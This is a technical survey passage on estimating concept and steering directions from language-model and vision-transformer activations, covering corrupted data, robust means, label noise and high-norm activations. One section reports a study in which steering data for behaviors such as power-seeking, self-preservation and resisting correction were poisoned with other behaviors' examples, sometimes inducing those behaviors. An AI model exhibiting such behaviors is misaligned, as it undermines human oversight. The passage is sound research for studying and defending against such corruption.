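With real activations, nobody knows the correct concept direction, so it is hard to measure how much a few bad examples distort an estimate. An experimenter can instead start with data that work well, replace a known share with bad examples, and measure how far the estimate moves. The most thorough experiment of this kind on language models uses mean differences rather than trained classifiers, and mainly corrupts the content and labels of examples, not their norms.

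### Four kinds of corrupted steering data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Their six datasets cover coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, self-preservation and resisting correction. Each dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair shows the behavior. They computed the mean difference from 800 pairs and tested steering on the other 200.

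They corrupted the training pairs in four ways:

- Random text: strings of random characters, of realistic length, replace some of the answers.
- Swapped labels: the two answers in a pair trade places.
- Another behavior: pairs from one of the other five datasets replace some of the original pairs.
- Artificial activations: a cluster making up 30% of the data turns the steering vector by a chosen angle.

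The main metric is the difference between the two answers' logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), averaged over the test questions. Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and used the same strength for every corrupted one.

Corruption of any kind had little effect on steering when it affected up to 10 to 20% of the pairs. Random text did little harm even at 40%. Swapped labels weakened steering considerably for most behaviors when more than 20% of the pairs had them. Examples of another behavior did the most damage and could also make the model show that behavior. In a few cases, Mistral and OLMo lost some of the intended behavior without gaining the injected one.

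Another language model's ratings of free-form answers were noisier but broadly agreed. Scores on 100 general-knowledge questions hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities could miss the corruption.

### Shorter vectors and turned vectors

The expected effect on a mean difference is easy to calculate. Let v be the clean mean difference, and suppose that a share ε of the pairs is replaced by pairs with mean difference u. The result is

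$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v+\varepsilon\,u .$$

If the corrupted examples are random text, both classes have the same average, so u is zero. If they are examples with swapped labels, u equals −v. If they come from another behavior, u is that behavior's steering vector.

The table gives the share of the original length that remains along v and the angle by which the vector turns. The second-to-last row uses the cosine similarity that Anderson and colleagues measured between coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction, and the last row uses the one they measured between coordinating with other AIs and seeking power. The calculation assumes that u and v are equally long and ignores sampling error.

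| Corruption | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.90, 0° | 0.80, 0° | 0.70, 0° | 0.60, 0° |
| Swapped labels | 0.80, 0° | 0.60, 0° | 0.40, 0° | 0.20, 0° |
| Opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) | 0.83, 5° | 0.67, 13° | 0.50, 24° | 0.33, 42° |
| Similar behavior (cosine 0.80) | 0.98, 4° | 0.96, 7° | 0.94, 11° | 0.92, 15° |

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text and swapped labels shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction, while examples of another behavior both shortened and turned it. Examples of behaviors similar to the intended one had smaller and less consistent effects on the intended behavior, and sometimes improved it.

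Because the steering strength was fixed, a shorter vector steered less. Anderson and colleagues point out that retuning the strength would undo most of the damage from random text and swapped labels. A concept direction has unit length, so these two kinds of corruption mainly make it noisier. With 40% of labels swapped, the signal shrinks to a fifth of its original size while the sampling error stays about the same.

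### A cone of effective directions

Anderson and colleagues used artificial activations to rotate the steering vector away from its clean direction. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between runs. Moderate rotations often left steering effective and sometimes improved it. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean one. The cone's width depends on the model and the behavior.

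Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason for such a cone. To a first approximation, some directions in activation space have no effect on later layers, so adding a component along them doesn't change the output. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits in a Llama model and a Qwen model, and the measured trait changed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

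This result doesn't show how wide the cone is, because the added vectors had length 1. Adding one would turn a steering vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 6 degrees. In another comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects on Llama's output, but this could also happen if neither had much effect.

A steering test can therefore miss a large error in the direction. If a remedy for high-norm examples rotates a vector by 20 degrees and steering stays the same, the original direction may have been fine, or both directions may lie inside the cone.

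### The Lee–Valiant mean

Anderson and colleagues tried to repair the steering vector by replacing each class average with a robust mean. The most successful was an estimator from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It works in three steps:

1. Compute a rough center κ from part of the data, using a coordinate-wise median of means.
2. Measure each example's distance from κ and set aside the t farthest examples.
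3. Average the deviations from κ of the examples used in neither step, and add the result to κ:

$$\hat\mu=\kappa+\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(x_i-\kappa).$$

The sum is divided by the total number of examples n, so every example left out counts as if it were at κ. In the original algorithm, an example's deviation enters the sum either in full or not at all, although Anderson and colleagues describe the method as reducing the weight of distant points in proportion to their distance.

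Lee and Valiant designed the estimator for clean data with heavy tails and proved that its error is close to the smallest possible. The proof doesn't cover corrupted data. Even at its loosest settings, the proof requires about 28 billion examples, although Lee and Valiant didn't try to reduce the constants. The estimator's success on 800 pairs is therefore an empirical finding.

With random text as the corruption, the Lee–Valiant vector steered as well as the clean mean difference up to 30% corruption. It also nearly matched the clean result when the corruption was examples of an opposed behavior or swapped labels, except with 40% of labels swapped. On uncorrupted data, using it barely reduced steering performance. For swapped labels, it helped by restoring the vector's length, while the angle stayed about the same as without Lee–Valiant estimation.

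The robust estimator was much less reliable when the injected behavior resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples contaminated the wealth-seeking data, the robust vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary mean difference was, because the estimator had removed wealth-seeking examples and kept the injected ones.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share ε of one class is bad, that the good and bad examples have means a distance D apart, and that their total variances are s² and s_b². If the rough center is near the overall mean, the bad examples are farther from it on average only if

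$$s_b^2+(1-2\varepsilon)D^2>s^2 .$$

When D is small, as it can be for similar behaviors, the method removes more examples from whichever group is more spread out. With swapped labels, the two groups have about equal variance, so the bad examples are farther away on average, but the difference in average squared distance shrinks from 0.8D² at 10% corruption to 0.2D² at 40%. This may explain why the method weakened at 40%.

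Other robust means helped less. Anderson and colleagues tested median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and quantum entropy scoring, a method for finding examples far out along the directions of greatest variance. Most gave nearly the same steering as the corrupted mean difference. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Taking a robust mean of the differences within each pair usually worked worse too.

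With a larger set of 8,068 training pairs, the results varied less between runs, but corruption still did harm, which the Lee–Valiant mean only partly corrected.

### Robust means with fewer examples than dimensions

Anderson and colleagues chose these estimators based on an earlier comparison in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). The comparison covered simple methods, such as coordinate-wise medians and the geometric median, and newer algorithms that check the covariance matrix for corruption.

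Two of the newer algorithms, eigenvalue filtering and quantum entropy scoring, failed badly at first because of how they decide when to stop pruning. Eigenvalue filtering finds the direction in which the data varies most. If the variance in that direction exceeds a threshold, it removes examples far out along it and repeats. Quantum entropy scoring uses the same threshold. For data with a true variance of 1 in every direction and 10% expected corruption, the threshold is about 1.7. But with as many dimensions as examples, the largest sample variance of clean data is about 4, so both algorithms keep removing good examples until few are left.

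Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}+\frac{10}{\sqrt n}\right)^2,$$

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. This gives about 6 for 500 examples in 500 dimensions. The next table shows the distance between the estimated and true mean in a simple simulation with 500 dimensions and 10% corruption. The last row is calculated from the number of clean examples.

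| Estimator | 500 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvalue filtering, old threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvalue filtering, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, old threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Mean of the clean examples only | 1.05 | 1.67 |

In a related simulation, Anderson and Phillips placed the bad examples in a tight cluster as far from the true mean as a typical good example. The geometric median and a simplified Lee–Valiant mean, which averages only the examples left after the first two steps, both did considerably worse than the filters. The condition above predicts this for Lee–Valiant, because the good examples are more spread out and lie farther from the overall mean than the cluster does. The condition does not explain why Lee–Valiant nearly matched the clean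 mean when the variance was larger.

No method noticeably beat the plain mean on clean Gaussian data. The plain mean was also as good as any alternative when the corruption removed good examples instead of adding bad ones. Overestimating the share of bad examples made the Lee–Valiant mean significantly worse on clean data. This matters because the comparison generally gave the algorithms the true share of corruption, which a researcher would have to guess.

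Anderson and Phillips also used activations from the last layers of four language models. They collected 400 sentences in which "field" means land and 400 in which it means an area of study, and tried to recover the average activation of the first meaning after mixing in examples of the second. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean average in all four models, and Lee–Valiant did so in three. Eigenvalue filtering failed even with the new threshold. On the uncorrupted sentences, no method was significantly better than the plain mean.

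Quantum entropy scoring also needed a rule to work on these activations, which stops pruning once the method has removed twice the expected share of bad examples. Without this rule, it removed too many examples. On the steering data, it often removed none. Researchers who use such a method should therefore check how many examples it drops.

### Wrong labels in trained probes

Wrong labels can affect a trained classifier quite differently from a mean difference. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, fitted logistic probes to frozen features of 5,000 small images in ten classes and replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. The default ridge penalty was weak, equivalent to λ = 0.0001 in the notation used here. For the tuned probes, they fitted on 4,000 of the images and chose the penalty using the other 1,000, which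 had clean labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Image network | Clean labels, default penalty | 40% wrong labels, default penalty | 40% wrong labels, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.9% |

Tuning an ordinary ridge penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy without a robust loss. Keeping only the directions of greatest variance also helped, but in every case it helped less than tuning the penalty. The first 40 directions contained at least 98.5% of the separation between class means, so the weakly penalized probes probably used the remaining directions to fit wrong labels.

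However, a stronger penalty makes a logistic probe more sensitive to high-norm inputs, as the hundred-point example showed. A penalty that works well against wrong labels may therefore work poorly on data with massive activations, unless the researcher also clips or removes the high-norm inputs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model probes on 113 classification datasets with up to half of the training labels flipped. It compared ridge-penalized logistic regression on Gemma-2-9B activations with probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned features. On average, the autoencoder probes did no better at any level of label noise. Because the validation labels were corrupted too, Kantamneni and colleagues did not use validation scores to choose between the two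 methods.

### The missing experiment on large norms

No published experiment appears to add high-norm activations to a probe's training set and measure how far the fitted direction turns. Anderson and colleagues came closest, but their artificial activations made up 30% of the data. At that share, the artificial pairs' mean difference needs to be only 2.3 times as long as the clean pairs' to turn the fitted direction by 45 degrees. Massive activations are usually much rarer and have much larger norms. The experiment also used a mean difference, so it can't show how a logistic probe's margins and ridge penalty would change the outcome.

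Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tested trimming by distance on linear support vector machines in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They added bad examples to the training data, then removed any example too far from its class center before training. On two image datasets, error stayed at or below 4% in their tests, even with 30% added data, when the trimming used the true class centers. When it used centers estimated from the corrupted data, error on one of these datasets, a set of handwritten digits, reached 40%. On movie reviews, adding 3% bad examples raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the true centers.

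These examples were worst cases chosen to stay within the trimming limits, so accidental high-norm inputs should be easier to remove. But the large gap between the true and estimated centers supports estimating the center robustly before clipping or trimming.

Anderson and Phillips also ran a simulation in which they drew the good examples from a heavy-tailed t-distribution, which gave them very unequal norms. Even after a cluster of bad examples was added, several robust means, including eigenvalue filtering and quantum entropy scoring, were more accurate than the plain mean of the good examples alone. Robust averaging can therefore help even when every example is valid, if a few have very large norms.

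In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, start tokens with massive activations make up 60 of 1,000 positives and 40 of 1,000 negatives. If the Lee–Valiant mean computes its rough center from half of each class, these tokens move the center by about 56 in the positive class and 37 in the negative class. They are still by far the most distant examples, so the second step removes them all if t is large enough. The simplified version then eliminates their effect on the mean difference. The original formula treats every removed example as if it were at the rough center, so it would only reduce the error from about 19 to 10.

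## Measurements of rescaling or removing high-norm activations

Unit normalization discards each activation's norm, so it lowers a probe's accuracy if the norm carries information about the label. In language models, this loss in accuracy appears negligible. Removing high-norm activations is riskier because in some vision transformers the patches with the largest norms hold more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do.

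### Probes on raw, unit-length and norm-only activations

Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each of seven language models and four datasets. One used the raw activations, one used activations divided by their norm, and one used only the norm. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven models and for Gemma 2 9B alone.

| Dataset | Raw | Unit length | Norm only | Gemma, raw | Gemma, unit length |
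|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 73.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1 | 88.1 | 50.3 | 71.6 | 71.0 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 79.0 | 78.9 | 51.3 | 65.9 | 65.0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 84.9 | 84.8 | 52.2 | 75.4 | 74.5 |

Normalization lowered accuracy in 13 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in 10 and left it unchanged in 5. No change exceeded 0.9 percentage points. The norm-only probes had accuracies close to chance, between 45.2% and 57.9%.

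The difficulty of this test depends on which token the probes read, which Aparin and Gaintseva don't state. They took their steering directions from the last token of the prompt. At that position, the standard deviation of the norms was only 6 to 9% of their mean in the six Llama and Qwen models, so dividing by the norm could change little. Over all prompt tokens, it was 126% to 479% of the mean in the same models.

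Gemma is the exception, with last-token norms whose standard deviation was 53% of their mean, yet normalization still lowered probe accuracy by less than one point. Gemma's probes were also the least accurate on every dataset, even compared with those of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Unit normalization did not close any of this gap, as it should have if unequal norms were the cause.

Probes with equal accuracy can have different directions. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't compare the weight vectors of the raw and normalized probes, so their results show that normalization loses little accuracy but don't show whether it improves the concept direction.

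Normalization also changes the effect of the ridge penalty. If ordinary activations have a norm of 47, as in LLaMA2-7B, the weight vector must be 47 times as long after normalization to produce the same scores. λ must then be about 2,200 (47²) times smaller to keep the penalty the same. If λ is unchanged, the probe moves toward the mean difference of the normalized activations, and any change in accuracy reflects both the normalization and the stronger penalty.

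Norm matters more when a researcher steers the model. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target, then multiplied its norm by a chosen factor. With a target of 0.7 and the original norm, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose to 152 times its usual value. Increasing the norm by 20% reduced this to 84 times and raised the gain in the intended behavior from 3.5 to 4.8 points.

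A model with 84 times its usual perplexity is still useless. At a target of 0.3, where the damage was tolerable, perplexity was 1.71 times usual with the original norm and 1.69 times usual with the larger one. The steering direction always came from raw activations, so the experiment varied only the norm of the activation being changed and did not test how the norms of the examples behind the direction affect the result.

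### A bird classifier that failed without norms

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing norms cut a classifier's accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, which seems to contradict the finding that normalization reduces accuracy only slightly.

The classifier is a concept bottleneck model. A network first scores 112 visual attributes of a bird, such as a curved beak, and a second classifier then predicts one of 200 species from those scores. The score for attribute i is a dot product between the image's feature vector g and a weight vector:

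$$w_i\cdot g=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta_i .$$

Saralajew and colleagues trained four versions of the model, fixing neither norm, one of them or both at 1.

| Norms fixed at 1 | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.8% | 39.8% |
| Features | 81.2% | 18.3% |
| Weights | 83.6% | 40.4% |
| Features and weights | 81.6% | 3.4% |

Attribute accuracy, the closest counterpart to a probe's accuracy, changed by at most 1.6 points. If most attributes are absent from most birds, however, a classifier that always answered "absent" would also score well. The collapse occurred in the next step, predicting species from attribute scores.

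Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the norm carries information about the species, but their other experiments make lost information an unlikely reason for an accuracy of 3.4%. They trained models whose attribute scores are cosines by design, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen scores. Species accuracy was 72.1% when each attribute had its own projection of the features and 64.7% when all attributes shared one, so cosines can carry plenty of information about species. The comparison is loose because these models used a different network and images cropped to the bird.

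The compressed range of the scores is a more likely reason. With both norms fixed, every score lies between −1 and 1, which a sigmoid maps to a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. No attribute can then be predicted as clearly present or absent, and the second classifier must separate 200 species using small differences. The model was also weak to begin with, since a standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6% elsewhere in the same paper.

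Unit-normalizing the inputs to a linear probe corresponds to fixing only the feature norm. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed only the feature norm, the average length of the weight vectors grew from 0.98 to 4.30, which restored much of the range. A probe's weights can grow in the same way on normalized activations if the ridge penalty is weak enough. Saralajew and colleagues also retrained the whole network under each constraint, so the features could get worse, whereas fitting a probe does not change the network.

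The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The bird experiment is a good reason for caution when feeding probe scores into another classifier, but it is weak evidence against normalizing a probe's inputs.

In the unconstrained model, the feature norm had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of attributes whose scores were at an extreme, so images with long feature vectors tended to get confident answers about many attributes. Fixing the feature norm also had the benefit of reducing that correlation to about zero.

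### Averaging unit-length differences

When the training data come in contrasting pairs, a researcher can normalize the difference within each pair instead of each activation. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, call this method SAND. With dᵢ as the positive activation minus the negative one in pair i, the direction is

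$$s\propto\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

They derive it from a model in which the unit-length differences uᵢ scatter around the concept direction s with density proportional to exp(κ s·uᵢ), where κ measures how tightly they cluster. The log-likelihood of k pairs is then κ s·Σuᵢ plus a constant, so it is largest when s points along Σuᵢ.

Each pair contributes a vector of length 1, so one pair can turn the summed direction only by a limited amount. In the hundred-point example with its long positive at (1, 100), pairing each positive with a negative gives 49 differences of (2, 0) and one of (2, 100). Their plain average is 45 degrees off, while the SAND direction is 1.2 degrees off. Real differences are more scattered, so their unit vectors have a shorter sum, which one pair can turn further. If the other 99 pairs have an average cosine of 0.3 with the concept direction, their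 sum is about 30 long, and a single bad pair can turn it by up to 1.9 degrees.

Even before any normalization, subtracting one activation in a pair from the other mostly cancels a massive activation that both share. Normalizing the difference matters when only one of them contains a massive activation, or when their massive activations differ in size. Like unit normalization, it gives a tiny and mostly random difference as much weight as a clear one.

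On LLaMA-2 chat models, Nguyen and Leng found that the SAND and mean-difference directions were close, especially in the middle and later layers, even with only six pairs. The first principal component of the differences pointed in a different direction. A second version of SAND, which measures the length of each difference after a whitening transformation, gave nearly the same direction as the first. They think SAND agrees with the mean difference because activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone. The agreement also suggests that few pairs in their data had unusually long differences, in which case SAND would have had little to correct.

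The accuracy tests of SAND don't show whether normalization helps, because they compare SAND with principal component analysis and not with the mean difference. On TruthfulQA, SAND reached 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, against 58.2%, 54.2% and 69.8% for the principal component. The plain mean difference might have done equally well, since it points in almost the same direction as SAND.

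Agarwal found a gap between the mean difference and RepE, which normalizes each pair and then usually takes a principal component. If the SAND results apply here, taking the principal component probably accounts for more of that gap than the normalization does.

### How far outliers move an average

The geometric median, which limits the influence of distant examples, is only worth computing if it differs from the mean on real activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the geometric median and the mean on 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. The two were close in 15 of the models.

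The exceptions were two sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and two sizes of ModernBERT, a text encoder. In these four models, a small share of tokens with extreme norms made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of them, the mean also pointed 44 to 73 degrees away from the median (cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.29).

Simon and colleagues needed a center for training sparse autoencoders. A poor center leaves many learned features dead, meaning no input activates them. The table gives the share of dead features before training, for the layer of each model where the choice of center mattered most.

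| Model | No centering | Centering on the mean | Centering on the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, centering on the mean was worse than no centering. Norm clipping and unit normalization of a probe's training data carry the same risk. Among the robust estimators, trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians gave essentially the same results as the geometric median.

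Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median partly because, they write, it is affine equivariant. It is equivariant under shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, but not when each coordinate is rescaled separately. Standardizing the coordinates before computing the median can therefore give a different center than standardizing them afterward.

The 15 cases of agreement offer limited reassurance because only five of the 19 models are language models, and none belongs to the Llama, Qwen or Gemma families, where massive activations are often largest. The median also comes from only 500 tokens, a sample that could easily miss a spike that occurs once in a long text.

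Outliers can distort the overall mean more than the mean difference, because outliers shared by both classes cancel in the difference. In the earlier example, the LLaMA2-7B start tokens moved the overall mean more than twice as far as the mean difference. If the two classes had contained equal numbers of these tokens, the mean difference would not have moved.

### Dropping the first position

The simplest way to remove high-norm activations is to skip the first token of each text. Delisle and Tan (2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) measured how well this works by computing the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Massive activations can push this share close to 100%. The measurements below come from middle layers and texts of up to 128 tokens.

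| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping the first position solved the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start token, but it hardly changed the share in Qwen and Pythia.

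Shares this close to 100% barely change even when much of the spike is removed. The change is easier to see in the ratio of the first component's variance to the variance in all other directions. In Qwen, this ratio fell from 768 to 312, so about 60% of the spike's variance came from first tokens and 40% from later tokens. If all the spikes were equally large, there would be about two later ones for every three texts. Skipping the first token in Qwen therefore removes most of the high-norm examples, but enough remain to dominate the variance.

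In the two Llama rows, nearly all of the spike's variance is at the start token when the tokenizer is set to add one, but about a fifth of it is at later positions when the tokenizer is not.

Gemma's result is probably an artifact of how programs store batches of text. If the software pads short texts at the beginning, the start token isn't in the first position of the array, so a rule that drops the first position misses it. Excluding start tokens and other special tokens wherever they occurred reduced the share to 14.9%.

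Simon and colleagues found no notable gap between the mean and the geometric median in 15 models, including GPT-2, although GPT-2's first tokens dominate the variance here. Differences in layer or in the mix of tokens could explain this. Variance is also more sensitive to spikes than the mean, because it grows with the square of a spike's size.

### Filtering by norm

A norm threshold removes high-norm activations wherever they occur. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layer 7, each cutoff removed 0.8% of activations, about one per 128-token text, and cut the first component's share of variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result at layer 18 was similar.

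At layer 30, near the end of the network, cutoffs of 5 and 10 still reduced the share from 75% to about 8%, but a cutoff of 20 removed almost nothing. Spikes there are smaller relative to ordinary activations, so a cutoff that works in the middle of a network can be too high near its end.

Delisle and Tan then tested whether filtering and other preprocessing improve sparse autoencoders. Unlike logistic probes, these learn without labels, by minimizing squared reconstruction error. An example's contribution to that error can grow with the square of its norm, whereas its influence on a logistic probe grows at most in proportion to the norm, so autoencoders should be more sensitive to high-norm activations.

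They compared three kinds of preprocessing with none:

- Unit normalization divided each centered activation by its norm and restored the norm after reconstruction.
- Filtering left out training activations whose centered norm was more than ten times the median.
- Whitening put the principal components on more equal scales.

The table gives the share of variance outside the first component that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, averaged over three training runs. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than replacing every activation with the average. "Ordinary tokens" are those below the filter's threshold. Delisle and Tan report unit normalization for only two of the models.

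| Preprocessing | Tested on | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All tokens | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Unit normalization | All tokens | 0.138 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Filtering | All tokens | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Whitening | All tokens | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| None | Ordinary tokens | 0.136 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.198 |
| Filtering | Ordinary tokens | 0.134 | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.195 |
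| Whitening | Ordinary tokens | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

Unsurprisingly, filtering gave very poor results on the tokens it had left out of training. On ordinary tokens, it had almost no benefit in three models and made Qwen's autoencoder worse. Unit normalization made almost no difference.

Applying a probe fitted to filtered data to every token causes a similar problem. Training has not constrained the probe's score on high-norm tokens, and the score grows with the norm. In LLaMA2-7B, a start token with a norm of 932 and a cosine of only 0.05 with the weight vector scores as high as an ordinary token with a norm of 47 that points exactly along that vector. Anyone who trims the training data by norm should therefore skip or clip the same kinds of tokens when using the probe.

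Whitening gave a clear improvement only in Qwen, possibly because of how Delisle and Tan regularized it. They divided component i by √(λᵢ + ε), where λᵢ is its variance and ε is one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen, the average variance of the components after the first is hundreds of times smaller than ε, so whitening divides most of them by nearly the same number. It mainly shrinks the first component relative to the others, by a factor of about 100.

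Removing the first component before training and adding it back to the output afterwards gave nearly the same error in Qwen (0.202). Both methods change one direction and keep every token, and in this comparison they worked better than removing tokens.

In one test, Delisle and Tan fitted logistic probes to autoencoder features on four text classification tasks, using the 20 most informative features and averaging over up to 64 tokens. Removing the first component before training the autoencoder changed the average accuracy by less than one point in every model. Results for single tasks ranged from 2.4 points worse to 3.1 points better. A dominant direction can therefore seriously affect reconstruction but make little difference to classification. The probes used only a few selected features, so the result may not carry over to probes on the activations themselves.

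### What high-norm image patches contain

High-norm patches in vision transformers, unlike start tokens, can hold information that a probe needs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) fitted logistic regression to one patch activation per image from the largest DINOv2 model. They chose the patch at random, either from those with norms above 150 or from the rest. The table gives classification accuracy on some of their datasets for both kinds of patch and for the class token, an extra token that the model uses to summarize the image.

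| Dataset | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 object classes) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Average of all 14 datasets | 55.0% | 86.0% | 89.8% |

The high-norm patches did better on every dataset, although they usually lie in uniform background. Their advantage ranged from 2 points on one dataset of places to 74 points on car models.

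High-norm patches, however, held less information about themselves than ordinary patches did. A linear probe identified a patch's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from ordinary patches and 22.8% from high-norm ones. Reconstructing the patch's pixels gave an error of 18.4 for ordinary patches and 25.2 for high-norm ones. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

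Whether to remove these patches therefore depends on the label. If the label describes the patch, such as which object it belongs to, these patches are poor examples with high leverage, and trimming them is reasonable. If the label describes the whole image, trimming discards the most informative patches. Norm clipping or unit normalization would limit their influence on the fit and keep their direction, which probably holds most of the information, but Darcet and colleagues did not test this. Researchers who can use the class token instead lose little whether they trim these patches or keep them.

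Findings about high-norm patches in one model may not hold for another. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more networks and confirmed that high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 model tend to resemble their neighbors. However, they also found such patches in small versions of two other networks, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the larger DINOv2 models. The smaller OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a larger one.

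They also found that some patches in the second-largest DINOv2 model receive a great deal of attention without having large norms, although the earlier paper had treated the two properties as one. Using attention maps to find high-norm examples would therefore pick out some of the wrong patches.

For their probing tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues define high-norm patches as the 2% of patches with the largest norms in each model. This makes models easy to compare, but it labels 2% of patches as outliers even in a network that has none. Darcet and colleagues' fixed norm threshold of 150 avoids that problem, but the threshold has to be chosen separately for each model.

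Whether high-norm patches appear also depends on the layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw none at the output of the base-size DINOv2 model. Delisle and Tan measured the same size of model after layer 8 and found patches with up to 57 times the median norm, and a first principal component with 96% of the variance. The later layers probably remove these large norms, much as the last blocks of a language model do. Checking only the output can therefore miss outliers that affect a probe on a middle layer.

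For some image models, it is better to keep the high-norm tokens than to trim them. The Vision Mamba probes in *Norm or Direction?*, for example, use only the tokens with the largest norms.

Changing the network can make it unnecessary to choose between rescaling and removing high-norm activations. Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole image instead of storing it in patches. The high-norm patches disappeared, and the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8% in DINOv2. Delisle and Tan found that registers reduced the largest patch norm from 57 times the median to 1.7 times. Adding a register to the finished model and redirecting the output of 50 neurons to it reduced the ratio to 2.3 without retraining.

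## Repeated fits on resampled data

A researcher can fit probes on many random samples of the training data and average their directions, without changing the activations. Averaging reduces the error caused by random variation in which ordinary examples each sample contains. It reduces the error from a high-norm example much less, because that example appears in many of the samples.

### What averaging removes

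The researcher draws a random sample of the training examples, fits a probe and scales its weight vector to unit length. After K repetitions, the combined direction is

$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k}{\lVert\sum_k w_k\rVert}.$$

Each fitted direction consists of a part common to all samples and an error. If the samples were independent, the errors would partly cancel in the sum while the common part added up. Let ρ be the expected cosine similarity between two single fits. Two averages, each built from its own K independent samples, would then have a cosine similarity of about

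$$\frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten fits raises the agreement from 0.5 to 0.91.

Samples drawn from one dataset are not independent, because they share examples. As the number of fits K grows, the average approaches a limit that still depends on that dataset. For the mean difference, if every sample has the same number of examples from each class and the researcher averages the unscaled differences, this limit is the mean difference of the full dataset, so a long example moves it exactly as far as it would without resampling.

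### How often one example enters a fit

A full bootstrap sample consists of n draws with replacement from n examples. The chance that it contains a given example is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^n\approx 1-\tfrac1e\approx 63\%.$$

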